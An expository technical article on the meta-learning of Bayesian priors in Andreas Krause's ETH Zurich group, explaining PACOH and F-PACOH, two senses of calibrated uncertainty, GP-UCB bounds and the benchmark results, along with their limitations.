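# Meta-learned priors and calibrated uncertainty in the work of Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich

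## Priors, uncertainty and two meanings of "calibrated"

Between 2020 and 2023, Andreas Krause's Learning and Adaptive Systems Group at ETH Zurich, with Jonas Rothfuss as lead author, developed methods for machine-learning systems to learn their starting assumptions from earlier, related tasks. A system that has seen only a few examples of a new task relies mostly on those assumptions, and poor ones can make it confident where it should be unsure.

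In Bayesian terms, the starting assumptions form a prior, a probability distribution over functions or models that the user fixes before seeing any data from the task. Updating the prior with data gives the posterior. The spread of the posterior expresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the system itself, which more data would not remove.

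### What a prior does

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A mean function gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. A common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²). The lengthscale l sets how quickly the covariance falls as the inputs move apart.

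Conditioning a GP with mean zero, unit variance and this kernel on one noise-free observation, a value of 0 at input 0, gives a posterior mean of 0 everywhere and a posterior variance of 1 − k(x, 0)². This follows from the posterior formulas in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which Krause co-wrote at Caltech. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the variance at input 1 is 1 − e⁻⁴, about 0.98, and the 95% interval there is about ±1.94, hardly narrower than before the observation. With a lengthscale of 3, the variance is about 0.11 and the interval about ±0.64, although only the prior has changed. If the true value at input 1 is 1.5, it is well inside the first interval but 4.6 standard deviations from the mean under the second model.

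We can't tell from the observation which lengthscale is right, because both priors give the value at any single input a standard normal distribution and so assign this observation the same probability. The variance formula contains the inputs and the kernel but none of the observed values, so with a fixed kernel, a surprising measurement moves the mean without widening the intervals. In practice people tune the lengthscale to the data, but a handful of points is weak evidence for choosing it.

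A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead defines a distribution over functions through a probability distribution over the network's weights. A standard default prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight. The posterior has no closed form, so the user has to approximate it. The prior is also harder to judge, because a lengthscale at least describes the function, while nobody can readily interpret the variance of a weight deep in a network.

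### Learning the prior from other tasks

Related tasks might supply the lengthscale if the current task cannot. Meta-learning uses a set of related tasks to learn something that helps on a new one, in this case a prior. *PACOH* (Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) adopts a set-up that Jonathan Baxter proposed in 2000, in which an "environment", a probability distribution over tasks, generates each task independently. Each task has its own data distribution and its own small dataset. One of the paper's environments consists of calibration sessions of the Swiss free-electron laser, and another consists of health records from intensive care, with one patient per task. The set-up assumes that the new task comes from the same environment as the old ones, and this assumption can fail.

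There may now be few tasks as well as few points per task. A flexible prior, such as a GP whose mean function and kernel are neural networks, can then meta-overfit, which means it fits five or ten tasks so closely that it performs badly on the next. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues show this for a GP prior trained only to make the observed datasets probable, without regularization. In two synthetic environments, its error was clearly lower on the training tasks than on new ones. The gap was widest below about 100 tasks and vanished as the number of tasks grew.

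Meta-learning can even do worse than learning a task on its own. On a handwriting test with 30 training tasks, the same researchers found that MAML, a popular method that learns a good starting point for a network's weights, classified 69.3% of letters correctly. A BNN with a default prior and no access to the other tasks classified 79.5% correctly.

### Learners that choose their own data

Overconfidence costs most where the model decides what to measure next. Bayesian optimization is the standard case: a search for the best input of a costly function in which a probabilistic model chooses each trial. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of finding the hottest spot in a building by switching on sensors one at a time, each reading draining a battery. Their rule, GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), picks at step t the input x that maximizes

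μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x),

where μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation after the previous trials and √βₜ is a multiplier. An input can win because its predicted value is high or because the model knows little about it. The performance measure is regret, the gap between the value at the chosen input and the best value available, added up over all trials.

The earlier GP with one observation could guide a search with just two candidates: input 1, whose true value is 1.5, and a distant input already measured, without noise, at 1. The multiplier is fixed at 2. With the lengthscale of 0.5, the upper bound at input 1 is 1.98, so the search tries it and finds the better value. With the lengthscale of 3, the upper bound is 0.65, so the search picks the known input. This adds no information, so the search picks the same input at every later step. In *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in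 the Function Space*, which introduced F-PACOH, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) say they care about uncertainty estimates because a search may never query near the optimum if it lies outside the model's 95% bounds.

This overconfidence is also hard to detect, because the search uses the model to choose where to measure. It never collects the measurement that would expose the mistake, and every point it does collect fits the model. An ordinary regression model is tested on points that someone else chooses, and some of them will eventually contradict it.

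### Average calibration

The usual check on a model's uncertainty is to count how often its intervals contain the outcome. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) calls a forecaster calibrated if, for every level p between 0 and 1, the fraction of outcomes below the forecaster's p-quantile approaches p as the number of cases grows. A calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals therefore contain the outcome 95% of the time. This is average calibration, because the fraction is computed over many test points, regardless of which ones fall outside their intervals.

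To turn it into a score, choose levels q₁, …, q_H and compute for each the observed frequency q̂ₕ, the share of test outcomes that lie below the model's qₕ-quantile. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues define

calibration error = √[ (1/H) · Σₕ (q̂ₕ − qₕ)² ],

with 20 equally spaced levels. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the 95% quantile, the gap at that level is 0.15. Kuleshov and colleagues use a weighted sum of the squared gaps; taking the root of the mean keeps the score in units of probability, so that 0.10 means a typical gap of ten percentage points. The squares discard the sign. Intervals that are too wide and intervals that are too narrow can earn the same score, although for a system that acts on its intervals the second fault is usually the dangerous one.

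Bayesian models often fail this test because the model is wrong or the posterior is only approximate. Kuleshov and colleagues propose correcting this by estimating, on held-out data, how often outcomes fall below each stated quantile, then relabelling the quantiles to match. In the example just given, the old 95% quantile becomes the 80% quantile. The procedure lowered the calibration error of a BNN on all eight standard datasets they tried, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017 on their measure. It lowered that of Bayesian linear regression on six of the eight. The procedure needs enough held-out data, drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be used. A learner starting a new task has little data to hold out, and one that picks its own inputs changes the distribution as it goes.

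A useless model can also score well on calibration. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecaster that ignores the input and always issues the overall distribution of outcomes is perfectly calibrated. They therefore also ask for sharpness, which they measure by the average variance of the forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters, the one with tighter distributions is more useful. In Bayesian optimization, it also matters where the model's intervals are tight. If a model has the right coverage on average but intervals of the same width everywhere, σ is constant, the upper-confidence-bound rule reduces to picking the highest predicted value, and exploration stops. Srinivas and colleagues reject this greedy rule because it tends to get stuck in local optima.

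### Uniform confidence bounds

Theorists of bandit problems (repeated choice under uncertainty, of which Bayesian optimization is one form) and of safe exploration mean something stronger by "calibrated". Curi and colleagues state it as an assumption on a model with mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ · σₜ(x) for all inputs x and all steps t at once.

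(Their βₜ corresponds to √βₜ in GP-UCB.) The probability now applies to a single event, that the true function f never leaves the band anywhere.

The two meanings differ greatly. If 50 independent intervals each hold with probability 0.95, all of them hold with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. Neighbouring intervals from a GP are not independent, and under a correct model the dependence raises the joint probability, though never above 0.95. Allowing each interval a failure probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001 guarantees at least 95% for all 50 together, whatever their dependence. For normal distributions, this widens each interval from ±1.96 to ±3.29 standard deviations.

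Average coverage also doesn't depend on where the misses occur. Suppose 50 of a machine's 1,000 possible settings can damage it. A model whose 95% intervals contain the truth at all 950 harmless settings and at none of the 50 harmful ones still has exactly 95% coverage, and an engineer who checked only the average would accept the model. Uniform bounds rule out this case with probability at least 1 − δ, because they must contain the truth at every setting.

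Srinivas and colleagues need the stronger property for their regret guarantee. Their algorithm chooses the input with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the upper bound at the best input, and therefore at least the best value. The regret of the trial therefore cannot exceed the width of the interval at the chosen input, 2√βₜ·σₜ₋₁. The argument uses the bounds at only two inputs, but they have to hold everywhere because nobody knows in advance where the optimum is, and the chosen input depends on the data.

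For a finite set of inputs D, they prove that the bounds hold, using the same budgeting as in the 50-interval example. Under the model, the chance that f lies more than √β standard deviations from the mean at one input is at most e^(−β/2). Summing over all inputs and giving step t a share of δ proportional to 1/t² yields βₜ = 2 log(|D|t²π²/6δ). In their simulation, with 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, this formula gives a multiplier √βₜ of about 4.4 at the first step and 6.9 at the thousandth. Intervals that wide contain the truth far more than 90% of the time, so a model that is calibrated in the uniform sense can look badly underconfident on a calibration plot. The search did better when they divided βₜ by 5, which lowers the multiplier to between 2.0 and 3.1, but the proof doesn't cover values that small. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues use a multiplier of 2 throughout.

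The proof assumes that f is drawn from the GP used as the prior, an assumption that matters for the Zurich group's later work. A second version treats f as fixed and assumes a cap on its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from the kernel, where a large norm means that a function is rough relative to the kernel. Later work relies on the form of these bounds given by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. According to *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), their bounds are much simpler than the original ones but improve the regret guarantee only by logarithmic factors. Both versions depend on the choice of kernel. A function that is 0 at input 0 and 1.5 at input 1 has an RKHS norm of at least 1.5 under the lengthscale of 0.5 and at least 4.6 under the lengthscale of 3, so a cap of 2 could hold under the first prior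 but not the second.

The group's papers use "calibrated" in both senses. Curi and colleagues mean uniform bounds, and Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues, a year later, mean average calibration. Curi and colleagues also mix the two senses. They concede that neural networks do not satisfy their assumption in general, but say that the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues can make them do so. Recalibration does not guarantee this, because it corrects frequencies over independent draws from one distribution, whereas the assumption concerns every input and every step. Some large enough multiplier might make the assumption true for a given network, but recalibration offers no way to find it.

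Both meanings still appear in *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Krause's group on agents that learn a model of their surroundings and explore where it is uncertain. The paper defines an "all-time well-calibrated" model in the uniform sense and shows that GPs qualify if the true dynamics have a bounded RKHS norm. It states that its guarantees extend to other well-calibrated models such as BNNs. For calibration in BNNs, it refers the reader to Kuleshov and colleagues, whose method provides calibration only in the average sense.

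## PACOH: learning a prior from related tasks with a generalization bound

PACOH, short for "PAC-optimal hyper-posterior", learns a prior from old tasks by minimizing an upper bound on the error from using that prior on new tasks. The bound is PAC-Bayesian. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with a chosen probability, the true error exceeds the error on the training data by no more than a stated margin.

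### The bound for one task

A task has an unknown data distribution D and a dataset S of m points drawn independently from D. A loss function scores each hypothesis h, usually a function from inputs to outputs, on each point. The learner starts with a prior P over hypotheses and ends with a posterior Q. The true error of Q, L(Q, D), is the expected loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from Q on a new point from D. The training error of Q, L̂(Q, S), is the expected loss of such a hypothesis averaged over the points in S.

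Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues start from a bound by Alquier and colleagues (2016), in *On the Properties of Variational Approximations of Gibbs Posteriors*. For losses between 0 and 1 and a number β > 0 fixed in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

L(Q, D) ≤ L̂(Q, S) + (1/β) · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] + β/(8m).

The margin grows with the posterior's KL divergence from the prior. With m = β = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.175 at a divergence of 2 and 0.355 at a divergence of 20. The first regret guarantee for GP-UCB requires the prior to be true, but this bound only requires it to be fixed before the learner receives S. A poor prior therefore loosens the bound without invalidating it.

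For a given prior, the posterior that minimizes the bound is the Gibbs posterior,

Q*(h) = P(h) · exp(−β · L̂(h, S)) / Z_β(S, P),

where Z_β(S, P) is the average of exp(−β · L̂(h, S)) over the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = m, then Q* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior and ln Z_β is the marginal log-likelihood.

### Bounding the error on new tasks

With n tasks, the prior itself becomes the thing to learn. The meta-learner starts from a hyper-prior 𝒫 over priors and uses the n datasets to form a hyper-posterior 𝒬. On a new task, it draws a prior from 𝒬 and updates it with the task's data. The transfer error L(𝒬, T) is the expected error of this procedure over new tasks from the environment T. Nobody can compute it, but the multi-task training error L̂(𝒬, S₁, …, Sₙ) is available: it averages the posteriors' errors on the same datasets that produced them. Theorem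 2 of the PACOH paper connects the two. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every 𝒬 at once,

L(𝒬, T) ≤ L̂(𝒬, S₁, …, Sₙ) + (1/λ + 1/(nβ)) · KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + (1/(nβ)) · Σᵢ E[KL(Qᵢ‖P)] + C.

Here Qᵢ is the posterior for task i, the expectation runs over priors P drawn from 𝒬, and the user chooses λ and β in advance. The second term penalizes a hyper-posterior that strays from the hyper-prior. The third is small if the learned prior already lies close to what each task needs. For losses between a and b,

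C = (λ/(8n) + β/(8m)) · (b − a)² + ln(1/δ)/√n.

The proof uses an intermediate quantity, the expected error on new data from the n training tasks. This differs from the training error because each task has finitely many points. To bound the gap, the proof treats all nm points as one sample, and one prior together with n hypotheses as a single joint hypothesis. A change-of-measure inequality then replaces an average over the learned distribution with an average over one fixed in advance, and adds a term for the KL divergence between them. This divergence splits into KL(𝒬‖𝒫) and the n task-level terms, all of which are divided by nβ in the bound on the gap.

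The remaining gap exists because there are finitely many tasks. The proof bounds it by applying the same inequality to whole tasks instead of data points, which adds KL(𝒬‖𝒫)/λ to the bound. The hyper-prior penalty therefore appears once for each gap, so its total weight is 1/λ + 1/(nβ).

*A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2014) and *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2018) had already proved bounds of this two-level kind, but only for bounded losses. This excludes the negative log-likelihood, which grows without limit as a prediction gets worse. With a different C, Theorem 2 also covers "sub-gamma" losses, whose deviations from their mean have tails no heavier than those of a gamma distribution. For bounded losses, its bound is tighter than Pentina and Lampert's. In Amit and Meir's bound, the contribution of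 KL(𝒬‖𝒫) does not vanish as the number of tasks grows.

The earlier bounds are also hard to minimize because they contain the posteriors Qᵢ. For a neural network, finding each posterior is a separate optimization problem whose solution changes whenever the prior changes, so the meta-learner has to solve n such problems inside the main one.

### The optimal hyper-posterior

Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues remove the inner problems by using the Gibbs posterior for every task. Its definition gives ln(Q*/P) = −β · L̂ − ln Z_β, so the training error plus KL(Q*‖P)/β equals −(1/β) · ln Z_β. The posteriors drop out of the bound:

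L(𝒬, T) ≤ −(1/(nβ)) · Σᵢ E[ln Z_β(Sᵢ, P)] + (1/λ + 1/(nβ)) · KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + C.

With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, λ = n and β = m, the first term favours priors that make the observed datasets probable. Alone, this term is the objective of the unregularized GP that meta-overfitted in the synthetic tests. The KL term is the regularizer, with weight 1/n + 1/(nm). With five points per task, the weight is 0.24 for 5 tasks and 0.06 for 20. For 5 tasks, increasing the number of points per task from 5 to 200 would lower the weight only from 0.24 to 0.20, so more data on the old tasks can't make up for having few of them.

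The minimizing hyper-posterior has a closed form:

𝒬*(P) ∝ 𝒫(P) · exp[ (λ/(nβ + λ)) · Σᵢ ln Z_β(Sᵢ, P) ].

With λ = n and β = m, the factor in front of the sum is 1/(m + 1), whereas in a fully Bayesian hierarchical model it would be 1. Dividing a task's marginal log-likelihood by m + 1 gives roughly the average per data point, so a task with 200 points influences the prior about as much as a task with five.

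The other common choice is λ = √n and β = √m. It makes the bound consistent, meaning C shrinks to zero as tasks and data accumulate. With λ = n and β = m, the KL penalties fall faster, but C does not shrink to zero, because its first part stays at 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25 for losses between 0 and 1. With five points per task, the square-root choice gives the hyper-prior term a weight of 0.54 for 5 tasks and 0.25 for 20. It also reduces the influence of each task's own data, because the Gibbs posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/√m, so 25 points count as five. The PACOH paper uses λ = n and β = m for GPs. It cites *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain et al., 2016), which found that β = m gave much tighter bounds for simple linear regression with up to about 10,000 points.

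The conference paper states the theorem for all positive λ and β. A longer version, *Scalable PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning via the PAC-Optimal Hyper-Posterior* (Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues, 2022), appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2023. It keeps the constants but adds the conditions λ ≥ √n and β ≥ √m. Both choices above satisfy these conditions, so the algorithm stays the same.

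### Computing it for GPs and BNNs

Normalizing 𝒬* would require an average over all possible priors. Stein variational gradient descent avoids this because it uses only the gradient of ln 𝒬*, which doesn't depend on the normalizing constant. The method represents 𝒬* by a set of particles, each a complete vector φ of prior parameters. It draws the particles from the hyper-prior, then repeatedly moves each one along a weighted average of all the particles' gradients, with more weight on nearby particles. A repulsion term keeps the particles from collapsing onto one point. On a new task, the learner updates each prior separately and averages the predictions with equal weights.

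The hyper-prior is a normal distribution over φ, centred on zero. Its gradient pulls every parameter towards zero, as weight decay does. The user has to choose the variance, and the theorem applies only if they do so without looking at the training tasks.

In PACOH-GP, one neural network gives the GP's mean function. Another maps the inputs to features, and a squared exponential kernel compares the features. The marginal log-likelihood is exact:

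ln Z = −½ · rᵀK⁻¹r − ½ · ln|K| − (m/2) · ln 2π,

where r holds the differences between the observations and the prior mean, and K is the kernel matrix with the noise variance added on the diagonal. The term with the determinant |K| penalizes priors that spread their probability over very different datasets, and earlier work on GPs treats it as a built-in guard against overfitting. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues suspect that it works only for priors with few parameters, such as a single lengthscale, and fails when the mean and kernel are neural networks.

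PACOH-NN learns a prior mean and variance for every weight of a BNN. ln Z has no closed form in this case, so the algorithm draws L sets of weights from the prior and takes the logarithm of the average of exp(−β · L̂). Because the logarithm is concave, this estimate is too low on average. The bound contains −ln Z, so using the estimate gives a looser but still valid bound in expectation. With L = 1, the method would treat the data from all tasks as one dataset. The experiments used L = 5, which the paper describes as sufficient, but five draws are few for a large dataset. With β = m = 200, a difference of 0.05 in average loss between two draws makes one contribution e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large as the other, so the draw with the lowest loss practically determines the estimate.

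Dropping the inner optimization also saves memory. Amit and Meir's algorithm, MLAP, stores a posterior for every training task. In a test on synthetic sine curves, its memory use and computing time grew linearly with the number of tasks. PACOH-NN can process a few tasks at a time, so its memory use and computing time stayed constant.

### Benchmark results

Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues compared the two methods with a plain GP, a plain BNN and several meta-learners in five regression environments: a synthetic one built from Cauchy distributions, the SwissFEL laser, two sets of intensive-care records (Glasgow Coma Scale scores and hematocrit values), and temperature sensors in a Berkeley laboratory. The comparison dates from 2021 and the competing meta-learners from 2017 to 2019, so it doesn't cover newer ones. The table gives the calibration error on new tasks, averaged over five runs.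 The "unregularized GP" has the same kind of neural-network mean and kernel as PACOH-GP but no hyper-prior.

| Environment | Training tasks × points | Plain GP | Plain BNN | Unregularized GP | PACOH-GP | PACOH-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 20 × 20 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| SwissFEL | 5 × 200 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Physionet-GCS (coma scale) | 100 × 4–24 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
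| Physionet-HCT (hematocrit) | 100 × 4–24 | 0.277 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.302 |
| Berkeley sensors | 36 × 288 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.067 |

The gains are large on SwissFEL and the Berkeley sensors, where the tasks closely resemble each other. On the hematocrit data, the plain GP is the best calibrated method, although PACOH-GP predicts more accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 2.36 against 2.77. None of the methods is well calibrated on the hospital data. A forecaster with zero-width intervals would have a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.29 if half the outcomes fell above its prediction and half below. The scores on the two hospital environments are all close to that or worse.

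A PACOH method had the lowest prediction error in every environment, sometimes narrowly. On SwissFEL, the error was 0.372 for PACOH-NN and 0.376 for PACOH-GP, against 0.471 for the best competitor. The unregularized GP had an error of 0.974 there, compared with 0.876 for the plain GP, so learning from the other sessions without a hyper-prior increased the error. In the synthetic tests of meta-overfitting, PACOH-GP performed almost as well on new tasks as on training tasks. This is good evidence for the regularizer, but PACOH-GP also averages over several priors, which may account for some of the improvement in calibration.

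The classification test was the handwriting test on which MAML did worse than a plain BNN. It uses letters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 alphabets, and each task was to distinguish five letters of one alphabet after seeing five examples of each. PACOH-NN classified 88.5% of letters correctly, 9 percentage points more than the plain BNN, and MLAP classified 70.0% correctly. The reported standard deviation of PACOH-NN's accuracy is as large as its lead over the plain BNN. The calibration error was 0.091 for PACOH-NN, 0.135 for the plain BNN and 0.108 for MLAP.

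In the last experiment, the researchers used Bayesian optimization on a problem from vaccine design, finding peptides that bind strongly to a molecule of the immune system. The molecule comes in genetic variants (alleles), and each allele is a task. PACOH-NN learned a prior from five alleles. The researchers then searched more than 800 candidate peptides for ones that bind strongly to the allele that differed most from those five. They tried both an upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling, which draws one function from the posterior and tries the input that maximizes it. With the learned prior, both searches came close to the best peptide in fewer than 10 trials. Searches with a default BNN prior or a plain GP were still clearly behind after 50. The experiment covers one held-out allele and no competing meta-learner, so it is stronger evidence for learning a prior in general than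 for PACOH in particular.

### What the guarantee covers

Theorem 2 limits expected loss and does not promise that intervals contain the truth. With the log-likelihood as the loss, it doesn't even favour honest uncertainty. The true error averages the losses of single functions drawn from the posterior. For a GP with noise variance σ², posterior mean μ and posterior standard deviation s, this average at a point (x, y) is

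½ · ln(2πσ²) + [(y − μ(x))² + s(x)²] / (2σ²).

For a given mean, a wider posterior makes the loss larger, so an overconfident posterior can have a lower transfer error than a calibrated one. The improvement in calibration probably comes from the marginal likelihood in the training objective, which is low for a prior whose spread doesn't fit the datasets. No theorem shows that this improvement carries over to new tasks. Because the loss is averaged over new tasks and each task's data distribution, it also gives little weight to inputs far from the data, where PACOH's priors can be overconfident.

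"PAC-optimal" means that 𝒬* minimizes this particular bound for a given hyper-prior, λ and β. The particles only approximate 𝒬*. Strictly, the theorem gives no finite bound for them, because a finite set of points has infinite KL divergence from a continuous hyper-prior.

Rothfuss, Josifoski and colleagues computed the bound in two simple cases with λ = √n and β = √m. One was classification with linear classifiers in two dimensions, five points per task and δ = 0.1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only below 1, which required more than about 30 tasks. At 32 tasks, C alone is 0.49. Pentina and Lampert's bound also became informative at around 30 tasks but was always looser, and Amit and Meir's never became informative. With five tasks, as in the SwissFEL experiment, ln(1/δ)/√n is already 1.03, so no bound of this form can be informative about an error rate at that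 confidence level.

The other case was linear regression with the log-likelihood loss, where the bound stayed in the range of the actual errors. The researchers also compared it with a bound for per-task learning, in which the learner draws a prior at random from the hyper-prior and ignores the other tasks. The two bounds were almost equal for a few tasks, and the meta-learning bound became clearly better as tasks were added. The meta-learning bound can never be worse, because setting 𝒬 = 𝒫 makes the KL term zero and gives the per-task bound. Its advantage grows with more tasks and a vaguer hyper-prior, and shrinks as each task gets more data. Both are upper bounds, however, so the actual errors need not follow the same order. A per-task learner with a well-chosen prior could also do better than one with a randomly drawn prior. For large neural networks, the researchers expect their bound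 and all earlier ones to be vacuous, so the case for PACOH-NN rests on the experiments.

### Later bounds

Guan and Lu (2022), in *Fast-Rate PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning*, proved a bound whose penalties fall as 1/n for the hyper-prior and 1/(nm) for the tasks, without the constant gap that PACOH has at λ = n and β = m. In exchange, the bound multiplies the training error by a factor above 1, about 1.9 if both of its free constants are 2. This is worthwhile when the training error is close to zero, but not when the data are noisy. Like PACOH, the bound has a closed-form optimal hyper-posterior, but it requires a bounded loss.

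The same restriction applies to *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (Zakerinia and Lampert, 2025). Zakerinia and Lampert show that the usual proof of fast rates breaks down when tasks have different amounts of data, as when each task is a hospital patient, because the smallest dataset then limits the rate for all tasks. Their bounds avoid this limit.

All of these bounds concern an average over tasks, but a user usually cares about one task. In *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) train a network that takes a new task's dataset, compresses it and outputs a predictor. The amount of information that passes through the compression gives an upper bound on the predictor's expected loss on that task. Their PAC-Bayesian theorems again assume losses between 0 and 1 but hold for any data distribution,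 so the new task doesn't have to come from the training environment. A PACOH user could also bound the loss on a single task. The learned prior is fixed before the new task's data arrive, so the one-task bound applies even if the task is unfamiliar, though the KL term may then be large.

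## F-PACOH: keeping a learned prior uncertain where there is no data

A prior learned with PACOH can be far too confident at inputs where there are no data. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues show this for functions on the interval from −10 to 10, each a sum of three bumps whose heights and positions vary from task to task. They used an ordinary GP-UCB search to collect 10 training points from each of 10 tasks. They then learned the prior with PACOH-MAP, a version of PACOH that keeps only the most probable prior (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). On a new function, the 95% intervals were narrow across the whole domain, even far from the observations, and the true function lay mostly outside them.

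### Good calibration scores, bad intervals

The same year, PACOH had scored well on calibration, with an error of 0.038 for PACOH-GP on the SwissFEL laser. The two results are compatible because that benchmark tested calibration only in regions with data. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues split the first 400 points of each laser-tuning run evenly between training and testing, so most test points probably had training points nearby. A search also needs sensible uncertainty intervals at inputs that no earlier run visited.

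PACOH-GP and PACOH-MAP also differ in the number of priors they use. PACOH-GP averages the predictions of ten priors, and the variance of the combined prediction is the mean of the ten variances plus the variance of the ten means. If every prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 at some input but their means spread with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is about 0.51. PACOH-MAP has only one prior, so it lacks this added uncertainty. Neither paper measures how much each of the two differences contributes.

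The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable either. The PACOH paper averages the absolute gaps between stated and observed frequencies, and the F-PACOH paper takes their root mean square, which is never smaller than the average for the same gaps. On the absolute measure, a forecaster with zero-width intervals would score about 0.25 instead of 0.29, so PACOH's hospital results are slightly worse than they appeared in the earlier comparison.

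### Why regularizing the weights is not enough

PACOH's hyper-prior pulls the parameters of the prior, mostly network weights, towards zero. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues object that it is unclear what this does to the predictions, especially away from the data. The form of the kernel, in which Φ is the feature network, suggests part of the answer:

k(x, x′) = ν · exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² / 2l).

When all weights are zero, every input has the same features, so the function values at any two inputs have correlation 1 and one noise-free observation determines the whole function. The hyper-prior is centred on this prior, which is simple in its weights but extremely overconfident after conditioning on data. This would explain why the intervals in the experiment shrank uniformly across the domain and not just around the observations.

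### A hyper-prior over functions

F-PACOH (the F stands for "functional") regularizes the predictions directly. Its hyper-prior is a distribution over functions, whereas PACOH's was a distribution over priors. The learned prior should resemble this reference wherever the data don't justify a difference. For GPs, the reference has mean zero and a squared exponential kernel with a short lengthscale, much like the cautious default a user of Bayesian optimization would choose.

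F-PACOH needs the KL divergence between two distributions over functions. Shengyang Sun and colleagues proved in 2019 that this equals the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the KL divergence between the two distributions of function values at those inputs. Searching all finite sets is impossible, so F-PACOH averages the divergence over random ones, called measurement sets. Each contains 10 of a task's training inputs and 10 points drawn uniformly from the domain. The uniform points extend the penalty to regions without data.

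For a single prior with parameters φ, the objective to minimize is

J(φ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ { −(1/mᵢ) · ln Z(Sᵢ, P_φ) + (1/√n + 1/(n·mᵢ)) · E_X[KL(p_φ(h_X) ‖ ρ(h_X))] }.

Here mᵢ is the number of points in task i, h_X is the vector of function values at the measurement set X, and p_φ and ρ are its distributions under the learned prior and the hyper-prior. The first term and the weight on the second come from the PACOH bound with λ = √n and β = m. If both distributions are GPs, the KL divergence has a closed form:

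KL = ½ · [tr(K_ρ⁻¹K_φ) + μᵀK_ρ⁻¹μ − L + ln(|K_ρ| / |K_φ|)],

where μ is the learned mean at the L measurement points and K_φ and K_ρ are the two covariance matrices.

At a single measurement point where the hyper-prior is N(0, 1), an overconfident learned prior of N(0, 0.1²) has a KL divergence from the hyper-prior of ½ · (0.01 − 1 + ln 100), about 1.81, while a learned prior of N(0, 1) has a divergence of 0. With 10 tasks of 10 points each, the weight on this divergence is 1/√10 + 1/100, about 0.33, so the overconfident prior adds about 0.59 to the objective.

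Comparing the learned prior with the hyper-prior at a single point would not reveal the flat features described above, because a prior can have the right variance at every input and still have correlations that are too high. Suppose the hyper-prior treats the values at two distant inputs as independent with variance 1, while the learned prior gives them variance 1 and correlation 0.99. The divergence is 0 at each input separately but −½ · ln(1 − 0.99²), about 1.96, for the pair. After a noise-free observation at one input, the learned prior would have a standard deviation of only 0.14 at the other. The correlations matter especially because the kernel above gives every input the same prior variance ν, so F-PACOH cannot widen the prior only where data are missing. It can instead keep ν large and the correlations low, so that observations narrow the intervals only nearby.

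The penalty also applies to priors that are wider than the hyper-prior. At a single input point, it is 0.81 for a standard deviation of 2 and 0.32 for one of 0.5. It therefore pulls the learned prior towards the width of the hyper-prior, so how cautious the method is depends on the hyper-prior the user chooses.

F-PACOH-MAP, the version in the experiments, works as follows:

1. Standardize the inputs and outputs with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and initialize the networks for the GP's mean and kernel.
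2. Pick a random batch of 4 or 10 tasks and draw a new measurement set for each.
3. Compute each task's marginal log-likelihood and KL divergence, both in closed form.
4. Take a gradient step on φ, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 to 8,000 iterations.
5. On a new task, condition the resulting GP on the available data in the usual way.

The computation per iteration grows cubically with both the number of points per task and L. This hardly matters when measurements are expensive and datasets are small.

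### Distance from the bound

In practice, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues multiply the penalty's weight by a tuned factor κ, on the grounds that the theoretical weight comes from a conservative worst-case bound. They searched values from 0.0001 to 0.5, so the penalty had at most half its theoretical weight.

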